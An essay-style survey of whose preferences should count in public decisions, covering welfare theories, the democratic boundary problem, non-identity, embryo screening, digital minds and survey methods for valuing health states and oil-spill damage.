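The case for a list relies on examples of people with bizarre preferences. John Rawls imagined a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass. In Parfit's version, the man knows he could make great progress in applied mathematics and still prefers to count grass. Parfit also describes someone who most wants to cause as much pain as he can without being detected. On the Success Theory, each of these lives could be the best one for the person living it.

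A preference theorist may reply that real people, once they know the facts, don't want such things. Parfit thinks this defence is inadequate, because if an informed preference could be for something bad for the person, even in an imaginary case, then wanting something isn't what makes it good. He is right about the theory. But if informed people nearly always want what is good for them, someone specifying what people want can still use their preferences to measure what is good for them, without settling which explains the other.

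One problem with lists is that somebody has to write them. Another is that a person could have everything on the list and care about none of it. Heathwood suspects that Parfit was most attracted to a hybrid view, on which a life goes well when the person has good things and also wants or enjoys them. Under a strict version, the grass-counter gains nothing from counting, and a scholar who hates scholarship gains nothing from her learning.

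### What other people owe

Scanlon (1975) argues in *Preference and urgency* that the strength of a preference is a poor guide to how much help a person can claim. Even if a monument would be very good for the man who wants it, other people may not owe him much help with it.

Suppose a village council has one grant to give, and measures how strongly people want things by what they would give up for them. One villager would give up a decent diet to build a monument, so he wants the monument more than decent food. If his neighbour wants decent food about as much as he does, then he wants the monument more than she wants to eat properly. A council that went by strength of preference would fund the monument and leave her hungry. Most people find this plainly wrong. Scanlon concludes that we seem to judge the urgency of claims by an objective standard, one that doesn't rest solely on the preferences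 of the people affected.

Someone who thinks only preferences matter can explain part of this. The council can't see how much people want things, claimants may exaggerate, and nearly everybody wants food badly, so feeding people first would be a sensible rule of thumb. But the verdict seems the same even if the council knows the builder is sincere.

Scanlon admits that the reasons for using an objective standard seem inconclusive and possibly circular. If food is urgent because nearly everyone wants it, then the standard rests on preferences after all. If food is urgent because it matters more than monuments do, the monument builder will say that this assumes what he denies. As a way out, Scanlon considers treating urgency as a standard that people with different aims can accept in order to justify decisions to each other.

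A preference's authority also depends on what the person is asking for. The builder has a weak claim to his neighbours' money, but if he saves on his own meals to buy stone, hardly anyone would think they may stop him. A village that objects to gene drive mosquitoes on religious grounds is likewise asking others not to release them, rather than to pay for anything. This makes its claim stronger, although people in the next village may die if the mosquitoes aren't released.

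### Malicious wants and kind ones

John Harsanyi, an economist who built a utilitarian ethics on preferences, held that what a person wants is the ultimate test of what is good for them. But in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977) he refused to count preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice.

Without Harsanyi's exception, adding up everyone's gains and losses can favour cruelty. If a thousand spectators would each gain one unit from watching a man suffer, and he would lose 500, the sum favours the spectacle by 500. Harsanyi counts the spectators' gain as zero, so the victim's loss decides the matter. He argued that utilitarians count other people's preferences out of goodwill, and goodwill towards a person doesn't require helping them hurt someone else. In Harsanyi's view, the sadist remains a member of the moral community, except for the hostile part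 of his personality.

This gives the right verdict on the spectacle, but Harsanyi has to judge preferences by their content, and somebody must decide which ones are malicious. A man who wants a murderer to suffer may say he wants justice, and the rich may accuse a poor family of envy for wanting them to pay more tax.

Kind preferences can also distort a total. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that counting people's preferences about what others get amounts to counting some people twice. In his example, a town is choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre, and people who don't swim but admire athletes add their preferences to those of the swimmers. Similarly, if a thousand passengers had met the stranger on the train and wished him well, a hospital that added up everyone's preferences would treat him ahead of an equally sick patient whom nobody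 had met.

### Consumers and citizens

In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen distinguished two ways of caring about other people. If hearing about torture makes you ill, you feel sympathy, and you will be better off when the torture stops. If it doesn't make you feel worse but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, you have a commitment. People who act on commitments may knowingly choose what is worse for them, so an economist can't infer their welfare from their choices.

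Sen illustrated the point with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and is upset when he takes the large one. The second asks which apple the first would have chosen. The first says the small one, and the second replies that he has no reason to complain, since that is the one he got. If the first boy would have chosen the small apple out of sympathy, because the other boy's pleasure pleased him, he would have lost nothing. His anger suggests that he would have chosen it out of commitment to good manners, while still wanting the large one.

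In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), the philosopher Mark Sagoff drew a similar distinction for public decisions, between what people want as consumers and what they support as citizens. He asked his students about a plan for a Disney ski resort in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Few had visited the valley or expected to visit it if it stayed wild, while many more would have liked to go to the resort. Yet almost all of them thought the plan was wrong.

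Sagoff thought that an analyst who asks how much people would pay to keep the valley wild treats a belief about what is right as if it were a taste. Beliefs should be judged by the reasons and evidence for them, just as a jury decides whether a defendant is guilty by weighing the evidence, not by adding up what each juror would pay for a conviction.

Economists can fairly answer that students give up nothing when they oppose a resort in a classroom. If keeping the valley wild meant giving up a hospital, some of them might change their minds, and a government with a limited budget has to compare the two somehow. A majority may also sincerely judge, as citizens, that their neighbours' religion should be illegal, but that wouldn't make the ban acceptable.

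### Preferences as evidence

The most thorough recent case against relying on preferences comes from people who study AI. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues divide what they call the preferentist approach into four theses and argue against each.

1. People act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences, and a utility function can represent those preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people depart from this model in systematic ways and sometimes have incomplete preferences, for instance between a democracy where they risk poverty and a secure life without political freedom. They also argue that people construct preferences out of reasons, using concepts such as honesty, health and beauty. A bare ranking leaves out the reasons, so an observer can't tell how it would extend to a new choice.
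2. A rational agent maximises expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and designers should hold AI systems to that standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that agents with incomplete preferences can also avoid exploitation, by never accepting an offer worse than one they have already turned down. Full maximisation is often too hard to compute. The theory also gives no guidance on which basic preferences are worth having, so a consistent sadist passes its test.
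3. An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences. But people's preferences vary with context, depend on other people and change over time, so the system has no single ranking to match. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that the people who rate an AI system's answers mostly judge how helpful or harmless an answer is, and do not report what they would want for themselves. Their ratings are evidence about a standard.
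4. An AI system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a system that can write out copyrighted stories. Adding up their answers ignores the writers' claims, and it might be fairer to give the writers a veto. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that anyone could compute what would best satisfy all of humanity, or that any developer able to build such a planner would have an incentive to do so.

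One proposal is that people should negotiate standards for each role an AI system fills and hold the system to them. A good assistant admits that it may be wrong about what a person wants. When she faces options she can't compare, it helps her understand them and leaves the choice to her. It lets her values grow without manipulating them, and it might refuse a request to harm someone else. It still has to learn what she prefers in order to help her, but her preferences don't define what good help is.

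Human professionals already work much like this. An architect working for the monument builder should design the monument he wants, while a famine relief officer should feed the builder's neighbours first. Both can know how strongly he wants the monument and still act differently because they have different jobs.

But preferences still influence the norms of a role when people negotiate them, because what people accept depends partly on what they want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that where people reach no agreement, designers could use the norms people would hypothetically agree to. To work those out, the designers would have to decide which preferences the hypothetical negotiators have, including whether they have sadistic ones.

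Role norms also do not cover every decision. A health ministry has a well-established duty to prevent disease, but no established duty about whether a species of mosquito should exist. Someone who thinks only preferences matter could still favour role norms, because officials who follow them may satisfy people better than officials who try to calculate what everyone wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves distinguish the rule an agent follows from the standard for judging the results.

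### The three cases compared

| Position | The monument | The sadist's pleasure | The wish for the stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| All preferences count | Better for the builder than decent food | Good for the sadist, though the victim's loss may be greater | The recovery benefits the passenger, who never hears of it |
| Only preferences about one's own life count | Good for the builder if he wants building it to be part of his life | Good for the sadist if this is the life he wants | The recovery does nothing for the passenger |
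| All but malicious preferences count | Counts at full strength | Counts for nothing | Counts, because it is kind |
| Pleasure | Good if building it feels better than eating well | Good for the sadist, bad for the victim | The recovery does nothing for the passenger |
| Objective list | Depends on whether worship or achievement is on the list | Bad for the sadist as well as the victim | Good for the stranger only |
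| Urgency | A weaker claim to help than hunger | No claim to help | The illness gives the stranger a claim, and the wish adds nothing |
| Citizens' judgments | If he builds from duty, others should consider his reasons | A private taste with no place in public decisions | A commitment, which others can share or dispute |
| Role norms | The architect designs it, and the relief officer feeds people first | A good assistant refuses to help | A doctor treats the stranger whoever wishes him well |

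Most people with these views would refuse to help the sadist, but they would disagree if he got the same pleasure from watching an actor who feels no pain. A hedonist would have no objection, since there is pleasure and no victim. An objective-list theorist who thinks sadistic pleasure is bad in itself would still object. It is unclear how Harsanyi's rule applies, because the man wants to see suffering but nobody suffers.

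These accounts disagree most about the monument. If the wish to build it gets its authority from the builder's welfare, it may deserve a great deal of public money, but if the authority comes from urgency, it deserves almost none until his neighbours have enough to eat.

### Whether an informed want can be mistaken

Many preference theorists would give full authority only to the preferences of people who know the facts and reason well. This leaves open whether such a person could want something consistently and still be mistaken in wanting it.

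Parfit's best-known example is a man with Future Tuesday Indifference. He cares about his future as other people do, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on a Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about this. He knows that the Tuesday pain will hurt as much as pain on any other day and that he is the one who will feel it.

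Parfit argues that the man is irrational because he draws an arbitrary line between equally bad pains. A pain feels the same on a Tuesday as on any other day. Parfit compares him with a man who cares greatly about people less than a mile from his home and very little about anyone further away. Caring about nobody else would be deplorable but might not be irrational, and caring more about one's own community is not irrational. But this man treats the fact that someone is more than a mile away as a reason to care less about them. Followers of David Hume disagree with Parfit, holding that a desire is irrational only if it involves a false belief or bad reasoning.

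The philosopher Sharon Street took the Humean side in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). Richard Chappell describes her argument and answers it in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). Street asks what the man is like when Tuesday comes. If he then minds the pain as much as anyone would, his Monday self books a painful operation for Tuesday and his Tuesday self tries to cancel it, which looks more like a conflict between two people than one person's error. If he doesn't mind the pain even on Tuesdays, and feels it with the detachment of a Buddhist monk on hot coals, then he hardly suffers, and Tuesday is a sensible day for the operation.

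Parfit's own account of pain helps Street's argument. If a pain is bad because the person having it dislikes it, a pain the man doesn't mind isn't bad for him.

Chappell replies with a third version, in which the man's psychology is the same every day and his preference refers to Tuesday as such. The man must choose between two things a machine could do to him. It could give him intense suffering on Tuesday while making him believe that it is Wednesday, so that he can't detach himself, or it could give him moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses the moderate suffering, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses the intense suffering, he seems as irrational as Parfit said.

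Chappell has found the version that tests the principle, but his verdict on it is still an intuition, as he acknowledges. Street could agree that the man is extremely strange and still deny that he has made a mistake. It is hard to name a fact the man has overlooked, except that he has a reason to care about Tuesdays, which is the claim in dispute.

Street holds that what people have reason to do ultimately depends on what they themselves value. That is harder to accept when the eccentric is cruel. Allan Gibbard imagined a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants above all to make others suffer. On Street's view, he may have most reason to torture people. She can add that everyone else has good reason to stop him, and that his acts are immoral even if he has no reason to care about that. Parfit thinks this leaves out the most important point, that whatever Caligula wants, his victims give him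 a reason to stop.

Parfit, like C. S. Lewis before him, thought that some truths about what to want don't depend on anyone's attitudes. He argued that if there are no such truths, nothing matters. Gibbard, Street and other philosophers answer him in *Does Anything Really Matter?* (2016), and several of his critics hold that plenty would still matter even without such truths.

A specifier can usually act without settling this dispute, because people on both sides want to stop Caligula. The dispute matters more for ordinary impatience. Parfit notes that many people care less about pain the further off it is, and he sees the Tuesday man as a cruder version of them. Suppose villagers prefer a plan that spares them a mild nuisance this year, even though it means more illness in ten years. Some may doubt that the illness will come, and the ministry can check that belief. If others accept the forecast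 but don't care about pain that far off, Parfit would say they have a reason to care. Street would ask whether they would still not care after thinking it through by their own standards.

### What each position asks a specifier to do

If the ministry thinks welfare consists in satisfied preferences, it should measure how strongly people want each outcome, asking more about their lives as a whole than about passing wants. Under the Success Theory, it should then exclude wishes about distant strangers and forests. Harsanyi would exclude malicious preferences, and Dworkin would exclude all preferences about what other people get, including kind ones. On all these views, the ministry can ignore whether it approves of a villager's way of life.

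A hedonist would measure how people feel from day to day, including their fear of malaria and annoyance at bites, and could ignore preferences that don't affect anyone's experience. An objective-list theorist would measure health, schooling and freedom directly. She would use preferences mainly as evidence of what belongs on the list or, if she accepts the hybrid view, to check that people value what they get.

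If a ministry sets priorities by how urgent people's needs are, a count of sick children is more useful to it than a survey of how much parents would pay. The ministry should record what each person lacks and how badly they need it, and ignore how strongly anyone argues for a project that meets no serious need. It would still have to ask people some things, such as which hardships they find worst.

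Sagoff would have the ministry record what people would pay for nets and repellent separately from their views on whether anyone should alter a wild species. It would also record the reasons for those views, and officials would assess the reasons without putting a monetary value on them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have the ministry begin by asking what people may properly expect of a health ministry. It would use villagers' preferences to learn how to do that job well, and would turn down requests outside it, however many people made them.

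## Whose preferences count

Once the ministry has decided how much weight to give preferences, it must choose whose to count, and that choice can decide the result. Suppose 900 of 1,000 villagers favour releasing gene drive mosquitoes and 60 per cent of their 20 million fellow citizens oppose it. The release has majority support if the ministry counts only the villagers, but not if it counts everyone in the country.

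The ministry can't settle this by a vote, because it would first have to decide who may vote on the list. Arrhenius gives the example of Northern Ireland in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*. People there and in the Republic of Ireland voted on the Good Friday Agreement in referendums, while the British government represented the people of Great Britain. An old-style unionist might have wanted the whole United Kingdom to vote, and an Irish nationalist would have called the United Kingdom's borders arbitrary, though both could be sincere democrats. Arrhenius rejects some theorists' conclusion that democratic theory has no answer to such disputes, because a principle about who ought to take part can be correct even if nobody voted for it.

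### Members, the affected and the subject

The easiest way to decide whose preferences count is to list a community's members, usually a country's citizens or residents. But if any existing community is as good as any other, then a country that gives the vote to one person in a thousand is no less democratic than one that gives it to every adult. The political philosopher Robert Goodin thinks this refutes the view. In *Democratically Binding* (2011), he points out that if the view were right, campaigners for women's votes would have been wrong to appeal to democracy.

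In a chapter of Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), Goodin argues that territory used to work well because neighbours tend to deal with each other often, deeply, predictably and on many matters, so it made sense for them to decide things together. In a closed country, such as Japan before American ships arrived in the 1850s, the members, the people whom decisions affect and the people who must obey the laws are all the same. These groups differ when actions have effects far away.

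Many theorists prefer the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) introduces it with a novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. The climate improves in some countries, but others get worse storms. Even if every American had approved, the people in those other countries would have had no say.

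*Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (Goodin, 2007) shows that the principle is hard to limit. Suppose it covers only people whom the decision actually affects. People across the border are affected only if the villages vote for a release, so nobody could know whether they should vote until the vote was over. By then, the villages might have approved a release that those people's votes would have stopped. Goodin concludes that the principle must cover everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. But the choice of which options to vote on is also a decision, and almost anything could be an option. Applied consistently, the principle would give "virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere".

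Goodin accepts this as an ideal. He argues in the later essay that including unaffected people does no harm, because they will vote at random and make no difference to the outcome. But if eight billion people voted by tossing a coin, one side would typically lead by tens of thousands of votes through luck, so three thousand villagers who all voted the same way would raise their chance of winning only from 50 per cent to about 51.

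Giving people influence in proportion to their stake would avoid this. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, suggests measuring a person's stake as the difference in value to them between the decision's best and worst possible outcomes. A villager at risk of malaria would then have far more influence than someone on another continent who dislikes the idea of engineered insects. The specifier would have to compare one person's gains with another's, which raises the problems of aggregation. The political scientist Robert Dahl also worried that people who pay more tax might claim more votes.

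A third list contains everyone subject to the decision, meaning those who have to obey it. That seems too narrow in Goodin's example of a fishing quota, which binds only a country's own fishermen but affects foreigners who fish the same stock. The list can also include more people than expected, since many states claim the right to prosecute foreigners abroad for counterfeiting their currency or planning terrorism. It fits the mosquito release badly, because nobody has to obey anything when an insect is released.

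These theorists mostly ask who should vote, but a specifier can count people's preferences without giving them a vote. The ministry could survey villages across the border, hold hearings there, or compensate people for any harm. *Defining the demos* (2012) argues that only agents can have votes, though other beings also have interests, and that theorists should pay more attention to the limits on what a group may do. A town has no right to poison the river, and putting the question to a vote of everyone downstream would be a poor way to protect them.

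It seems best to consult everyone a mosquito release could seriously affect and leave the final decision to a smaller body. Konya and colleagues apply a similar principle to institutions and AI systems. They would align a local government with the people it affects, and align only systems that affect everyone with the will of all humanity.

### People who do not exist yet

Many of the people a gene drive could affect have not been born. Parents can speak for young children as their guardians because they usually know them and want them to do well. Goodin doubts that guardianship would work for distant descendants. If each person had two children and a new generation came every 30 years, someone alive now would have 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation, 300 years from now (Goodin mistakenly gives 256). Hardly anyone could feel a parent's concern for that many strangers, each of whom would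 also have about a thousand other ancestors from the same generation. Goodin would instead protect future people through public duties, perhaps with a Commissioner for the Future who could complain when a government breached those duties.

A commissioner would still face a puzzle about which people she was protecting. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future* (1983), Parfit imagines a community that adopts an energy policy he calls the Risky Policy. People live slightly better for two centuries, and then a catastrophe kills or injures thousands. What is now called the non-identity problem is an argument that the community has not harmed those people, even though it seems obvious that it has.

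1. Who someone is depends in fact on when their parents conceived them. If your mother had conceived a month later, she would have had a different child.
2. A large policy changes whom people marry and when they conceive. Parfit notes that a British miners' strike in 1974 made television close down an hour early, which changed the timing of thousands of conceptions.
3. These changes spread, so that after two centuries there may be nobody alive who would have existed under the other policy.
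4. The victims of the catastrophe therefore owe their existence to the Risky Policy.
5. If their lives were worth living overall, the policy was not worse for them than the alternative, in which they would never have lived.

The same reasoning applies to climate policy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains, strong action now probably won't make any particular person in the distant future better off.

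Parfit still thinks the Risky Policy is wrong, and rejects the claim that a wrong must have a victim. He tests this with two medical programmes. One treats pregnant women for a condition that would handicap the child they are carrying. The other advises women with a different condition to wait two months before conceiving. With either programme, 1,000 children a year would be born without a handicap rather than with one. If the government cancels the first, 1,000 handicapped people could each say that they would otherwise have been healthy. Those born handicapped because it cancelled the second could not say this, since their parents would have had other children instead. Parfit judges the two programmes equally worthwhile, but admits that some people he knows do not share this intuition.

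Tännsjö uses the non-identity problem to defend the all-affected principle against the objection that it demands the impossible, since future people can't take part in present decisions. He argues that major political decisions don't affect distant generations in the ordinary sense, because other decisions would have led to different people being born. This defense makes the principle irrelevant to some of the largest decisions people make. He still believes careless disposal of nuclear waste is wrong, and he wants voters to judge it as a moral question.

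A ministry can partly compare its options without knowing who will be born. Whoever they are, they will probably want clean water and no malaria, so the ministry can compare how well each option would serve the people who would live under it. It should also consider the near future separately from the distant one, because some children who would die of malaria without a release are already alive, and delay is worse for those particular children.

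### Choosing an embryo

Parents who use IVF can face the non-identity problem directly. Polygenic screening predicts a trait in each embryo by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants, and parents can use the predictions to choose which embryo to implant. In June 2025 the US company Nucleus Genomics began letting patients compare embryos on traits such as height and IQ as well as disease. US law largely leaves the choice to parents. As of late 2025, British clinics could test embryos for serious inherited conditions for which the regulator had approved testing, but could not use polygenic scores to choose between them.

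*Public views on polygenic screening of embryos* (Meyer, Tan and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 6,823 people in the United States in January 2022. Each person answered questions about one of three services: polygenic screening, gene editing of embryos, or a course for the SAT, a college admissions test. They were asked to imagine that the service was free and safe, that they were already using IVF where relevant, and that it would raise their child's chance of attending a top-100 college from 3 to 5 per cent. A randomly chosen half were told that one in ten people in their position used the service, and the other half were told that nine in ten did.

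| | Gene editing | Embryo screening | SAT course |
|---|---|---|---|
| No moral objection | 41% | 58% | 76% |
| Average stated chance of using it | 34% | 43% | 69% |
| The same, under-35s | 41% | 48% | 72% |
| The same, people with a bachelor's degree | 38% | 48% | 78% |
| Extra if told that nine in ten use it | 4 points | 5 points | 4 points |

The survey doesn't show how many people would go through IVF to screen embryos, or how many would pay. UCLA Anderson Review adds that people might answer differently if they knew more. But Meyer and colleagues chose an especially controversial use, so more people might screen for disease.

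Answers like these can also mislead a specifier because college places are limited. If nine in ten families used the service and each of their children had a 5 per cent chance of a place, those children would need places for 4.5 per cent of the year group, but there are places for only 3 per cent. Parents could each want the advantage and all be disappointed. Meyer and colleagues note that someone might want less inequality and still choose a technology that increases it.

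These are all the preferences of possible parents. In *Procreative Beneficence* (2001), the philosopher Julian Savulescu argued that parents should choose the child they expect to have the best life. If two embryos are alike except that one is predisposed to asthma, parents should choose the other. He applied the same reasoning to traits such as intelligence, though he thought the law should leave the decision to parents. Like Parfit's view of the medical programmes, his argument compares the lives that different children would have, and it does not require that anyone is harmed.

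Parents who accept this duty need to know what makes a life best, and they can't ask the child. If the best life is the one in which a person's preferences are most fully satisfied, parents might do better choosing a cheerful child who wants little than a gifted one who is never content. Few people who pay for screening seem to choose on that basis.

In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), Jürgen Habermas objected to parents genetically designing their children. A teenager can argue with the way her parents raised her and reject it, but she can't do the same with genes they chose for her. Habermas feared that she might not see herself as the author of her own life or as her parents' equal. He made an exception for preventing serious disease, because parents can reasonably assume that the child would agree.

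But nobody chooses her own genes, and a child whose genes are left to chance isn't obviously freer than one whose parents chose them. His objection also seems weaker against screening than against editing, since screening doesn't change the embryo and a 5 per cent chance of attending a top college is hardly a plan. It is stronger if the parents treat the score as a promise, because a girl whose parents paid for high intelligence may find it harder to tell them that she wants to be a gardener.

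The philosopher Joel Feinberg's *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980) offers a rule that parents can follow without predicting what their child will want. Children have some rights they can't use until they are adults, such as the right to choose a career or religion. Parents hold these rights in trust, and violate them if they close off the choices early. Feinberg was writing mainly about upbringing and schooling, but others have applied the idea to genetic choices. The rule counts against choices that would narrow a child's life to suit her parents, but allows those that leave her more options.

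It is hard to apply to a case Meyer and colleagues mention, in which parents have selected embryos for deafness. Editing an embryo to make the child deaf would take options away from someone who could have heard. But if parents select an embryo that would be deaf anyway, that child could never have had hearing, and the alternative was a different child. Someone who objects equally to both must either agree with Parfit that a wrong needs no victim, or hold that parents shouldn't create a child whose rights they know they can't respect. Deaf parents may also reply that their child gains a language and a community, and counting options won't settle how much those are worth.

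### Claimants made to order

Embryo selection gives parents a little influence over what kind of person will exist. Someone who could design minds could also choose what those minds want, and make them very easy to please. Suppose a company asks to flood the fields of 1,000 villagers to power a computer. Each villager would lose 10 units of satisfaction. The computer would run a million minds that want only for the computer's casing to stay grey, and each mind would gain 1 unit. The villagers would lose 10,000 units in total and the minds would gain a million, so a specifier who adds up satisfaction would have to approve the flood.

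Hemmerich (2023), in *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, argues that such wants are a problem for any theory that equates well-being with satisfied desires, because the theory needs a rule for adding satisfactions together. Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, avoids the problem by holding that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having the preference, and having a frustrated one is worse than either. On this view, the million minds add nothing, so only the villagers' loss counts.

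Fehige's view, antifrustrationism, has implications that are hard to accept. On this view, a woman with ten thousand satisfied wants and one frustrated one scores below 0, so it would have been better, as far as her own wants go, if she had never existed. The same is true of almost everyone, since almost everyone has some unmet wants. The view also implies that a world with no one in it would be better than a world of very happy people with a few small disappointments. It does not justify killing people, since most of them want to live, but many people will find it incredible that their happiness matters only as the absence of frustration.

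A less drastic remedy is to subtract a fixed positive level from each life's well-being before adding up the total. Moorhouse and MacAskill list this among several theories of how to value populations. If the level is 5 units, each mind in the computer scores −4 and the company can't justify the flood, while a good human life still adds value. But someone has to choose the level, and adding a person whose life is only slightly worth living would count as making the world worse.

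On Fehige's view, the company could also get what it wants by creating a million minds that desperately want the valley flooded. Their frustration would count once they existed, so the specifier would have a reason to give in.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss digital minds, which run on computers and might be able to copy themselves in minutes. If every copy had a vote, whoever could afford the most computers could win elections. A mind that doubled once a day would become 16,384 minds in two weeks, enough to outvote a town of 10,000 people. If every copy could also claim a basic income, the town would soon run out of money. A society that accepted such minds as equals would have to restrict copying or give up the rule of one person, one vote.

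Leaving digital beings out altogether could be just as bad a mistake. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe how people might err either way, by treating digital beings as property or by giving them full voting rights and quickly losing control of society to them. The rule that only agents may vote doesn't help here, since a digital mind could be an agent. It makes more sense to separate protection from power. If each copy of a digital mind can suffer, torturing a thousand copies is worse than torturing one, but it doesn't follow that a thousand copies with identical opinions should have a thousand votes.

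### Signs of a badly drawn constituency

The list is flawed if one side can win by adding people to it. The specifier can check by leaving out everyone an interested party created or brought in and seeing whether the result changes. In the valley, flooding wins only if the company's minds count. Parents create voters too, but slowly, and their children often vote against them. Copies of a mind would probably vote as the original did, at least at first.

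A decision can produce the people who later approve of it, and this is harder to notice. Two centuries after the Risky Policy, survivors who knew their history might say they were glad of it, because they wouldn't exist otherwise. The people who would have lived under the Safe Policy could say the same about theirs, so a survey of either group can't show which policy was better.

For groups that already exist, Fung and Gray suggest using the all-affected principle as a warning. If a decision seriously harms people who had no influence over it, somebody should investigate, even if the remedy turns out to be compensation or a protected right rather than a vote.

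Election officials close the register before polling day to prevent late additions. The ministry could likewise fix its list of villages before announcing the options, so that neither side can redraw the list once it knows how people will answer. A closing date would also exclude everyone born later, so the ministry would still have to describe each option's likely effects on them.

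## Asking people what they want

Once the ministry has finalized its list of villages, it can ask the people who live there what they want. Health and environmental economists have developed most of the procedures for this, partly because their numbers determine which treatments a health service buys and how much a polluter pays.

### Scoring states of health

Some children who survive cerebral malaria develop epilepsy. To compare a programme that prevents epilepsy with one that prevents deaths, the ministry needs to know how people rate life with epilepsy on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1.

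The standard gamble applies the mosquito lottery to health. An interviewer describes a condition, such as epilepsy with a seizure every few weeks for life, and asks the respondent to choose between living with it for certain and taking a treatment that restores full health with probability *p* and otherwise kills him at once. She varies *p*, trying 95 per cent, then 50, then 90, then 60, and so on, until he finds the two options equally good. If that happens at 85 per cent, his score for the condition is 0.85.

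Time trade-off uses years instead of chances. The interviewer offers a choice between ten years with epilepsy and a shorter life in full health, and changes the length of the healthy life until the two seem equally good to the person. If seven healthy years are as good as ten with epilepsy, the score is 7/10, or 0.7.

The same man could sincerely give both answers. If he dislikes risk, the gamble makes epilepsy look milder than he thinks it is. Time trade-off can make it look worse, because he gives up the last years of his life, which he may not care much about. Suppose each year matters 5 per cent less to him than the year before. Seven healthy years are then worth about 75 per cent of ten healthy years, so his score should be 0.75.

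Health economists multiply these scores by time to get quality-adjusted life years. A programme that spares 1,000 people ten years of epilepsy gains 1,500 of these years if epilepsy scores 0.85, and 3,000 if it scores 0.7. The ministry could therefore double the programme's measured benefit just by changing the question.

Some answers don't fit the scale well. A villager who believes that only God should decide how long she lives will refuse to trade away any time to avoid epilepsy, so the interviewer must record it as no worse than full health. Other people regard some conditions as worse than death. In *Modeling Valuations for EuroQol Health States* (1997), the economist Paul Dolan used time trade-off answers from 2,997 British adults to score a standard set of conditions. The set contains 243 combinations of five aspects of health, such as pain and mobility, at three levels each. The respondents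 between them valued 42, and Dolan estimated the rest with a statistical model. The worst combination scored −0.594.

### Putting a price on an oil spill

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef and spilled 11 million gallons of oil into Prince William Sound in Alaska. One estimate put the value of the recreation lost there at $4 million. But millions of Americans who would never visit the Sound were upset by the spill. Economists use the term "passive use value" for what such people would give up to protect a place. They can't infer this value from behaviour, since these people don't travel to the place or buy anything connected with it.

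Contingent valuation measures what people want by survey. Researchers describe a change that nobody can buy and ask people what they would pay for it. For Alaska's lawsuit against Exxon, Carson, Mitchell and colleagues spent 18 months developing the questions, then interviewed 1,043 people across the United States for about 40 minutes each (*Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*, 2003).

1. The interviewer described the damage. The oil had killed between 75,000 and 150,000 birds, but it threatened no species with extinction, and scientists expected the bird populations to recover within three to five years. She showed photographs of living birds and none of oiled ones, so as not to push up the answers.
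2. She described a plan to prevent another such spill. For ten years, two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the Sound.
3. She named a price, a one-off federal tax of $10, $30, $60 or $120 per household, which the researchers had assigned at random. She also read out some reasons people give for voting against the plan.
4. She asked how the respondent would vote at that price. She then asked again, at a higher price after a yes and a lower one after a no.
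5. She asked what the respondent had been assuming, and offered a chance to change a weakly held vote.

The researchers asked for a vote because it gives people little reason to misreport. If everyone will have to pay the tax once the plan passes, and a person's answer might affect whether it passes, nobody can do better than to vote for what they prefer. The follow-up question is less reliable, because someone who has just agreed to pay $30 and then hears $60 may vote no out of suspicion that the government would waste the difference.

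Support was 67 per cent at $10, 52 per cent at $30, 51 per cent at $60 and 34 per cent at $120. From the answers to both questions, Carson and colleagues estimated that the median household would pay $30.30. They multiplied the median by the number of English-speaking households, the population they had sampled:

$30.30 × 90,838,000 = about $2.75 billion

The original report gave this as $2.8 billion, using the median, which is the most that half of households would pay. Using the mean would have given a much larger figure from the same answers, because some people would pay a great deal. Counting everyone at the lowest amount consistent with their answers gives a mean of $53.60 and a total of $4.87 billion. Fitting a curve to the answers gives a mean of $79.20 and a total of $7.19 billion.

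The mean is the better measure for compensation, since the public's total loss is the sum of each household's loss. Carson and colleagues used the median because it depends less on the shape of the curve. They also chose the lower figure whenever theory didn't settle the matter, and counted "don't know" as a vote against. Those choices are good for a lawsuit, but a ministry trying to learn what people want has no reason to prefer an underestimate.

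The Exxon Valdez researchers also asked what people would pay to prevent a spill, although they thought the correct question was how much compensation people would accept for one, because if the public owns Prince William Sound, Exxon took something from them. Knetsch makes the same case for measuring losses in general by the compensation people would accept, which is usually larger than what they would pay. But respondents tend to find the compensation question implausible, because they don't think of a public place as theirs to sell.

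Some respondents also voted with a less effective plan in mind than the one the interviewer described. About a quarter thought the ships would prevent only some of the damage, and 7 per cent thought they would prevent none. If all of them had believed the plan would work as described, the estimated median would have been $42.

*Putting a Value on Injuries to Natural Assets* (Bishop et al., 2017) reports a similar survey, carried out for the US government after the much larger Deepwater Horizon spill in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010.

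| | Exxon Valdez | Deepwater Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Oil spilled | 11 million gallons | 134 million gallons |
| People interviewed | 1,043 | 3,656 |
| Response rate | 75% | 48% |
| Value per household | $30.30 (median) | $153 (lowest estimate of the mean) |
| Households | 90.8 million | 112.6 million |
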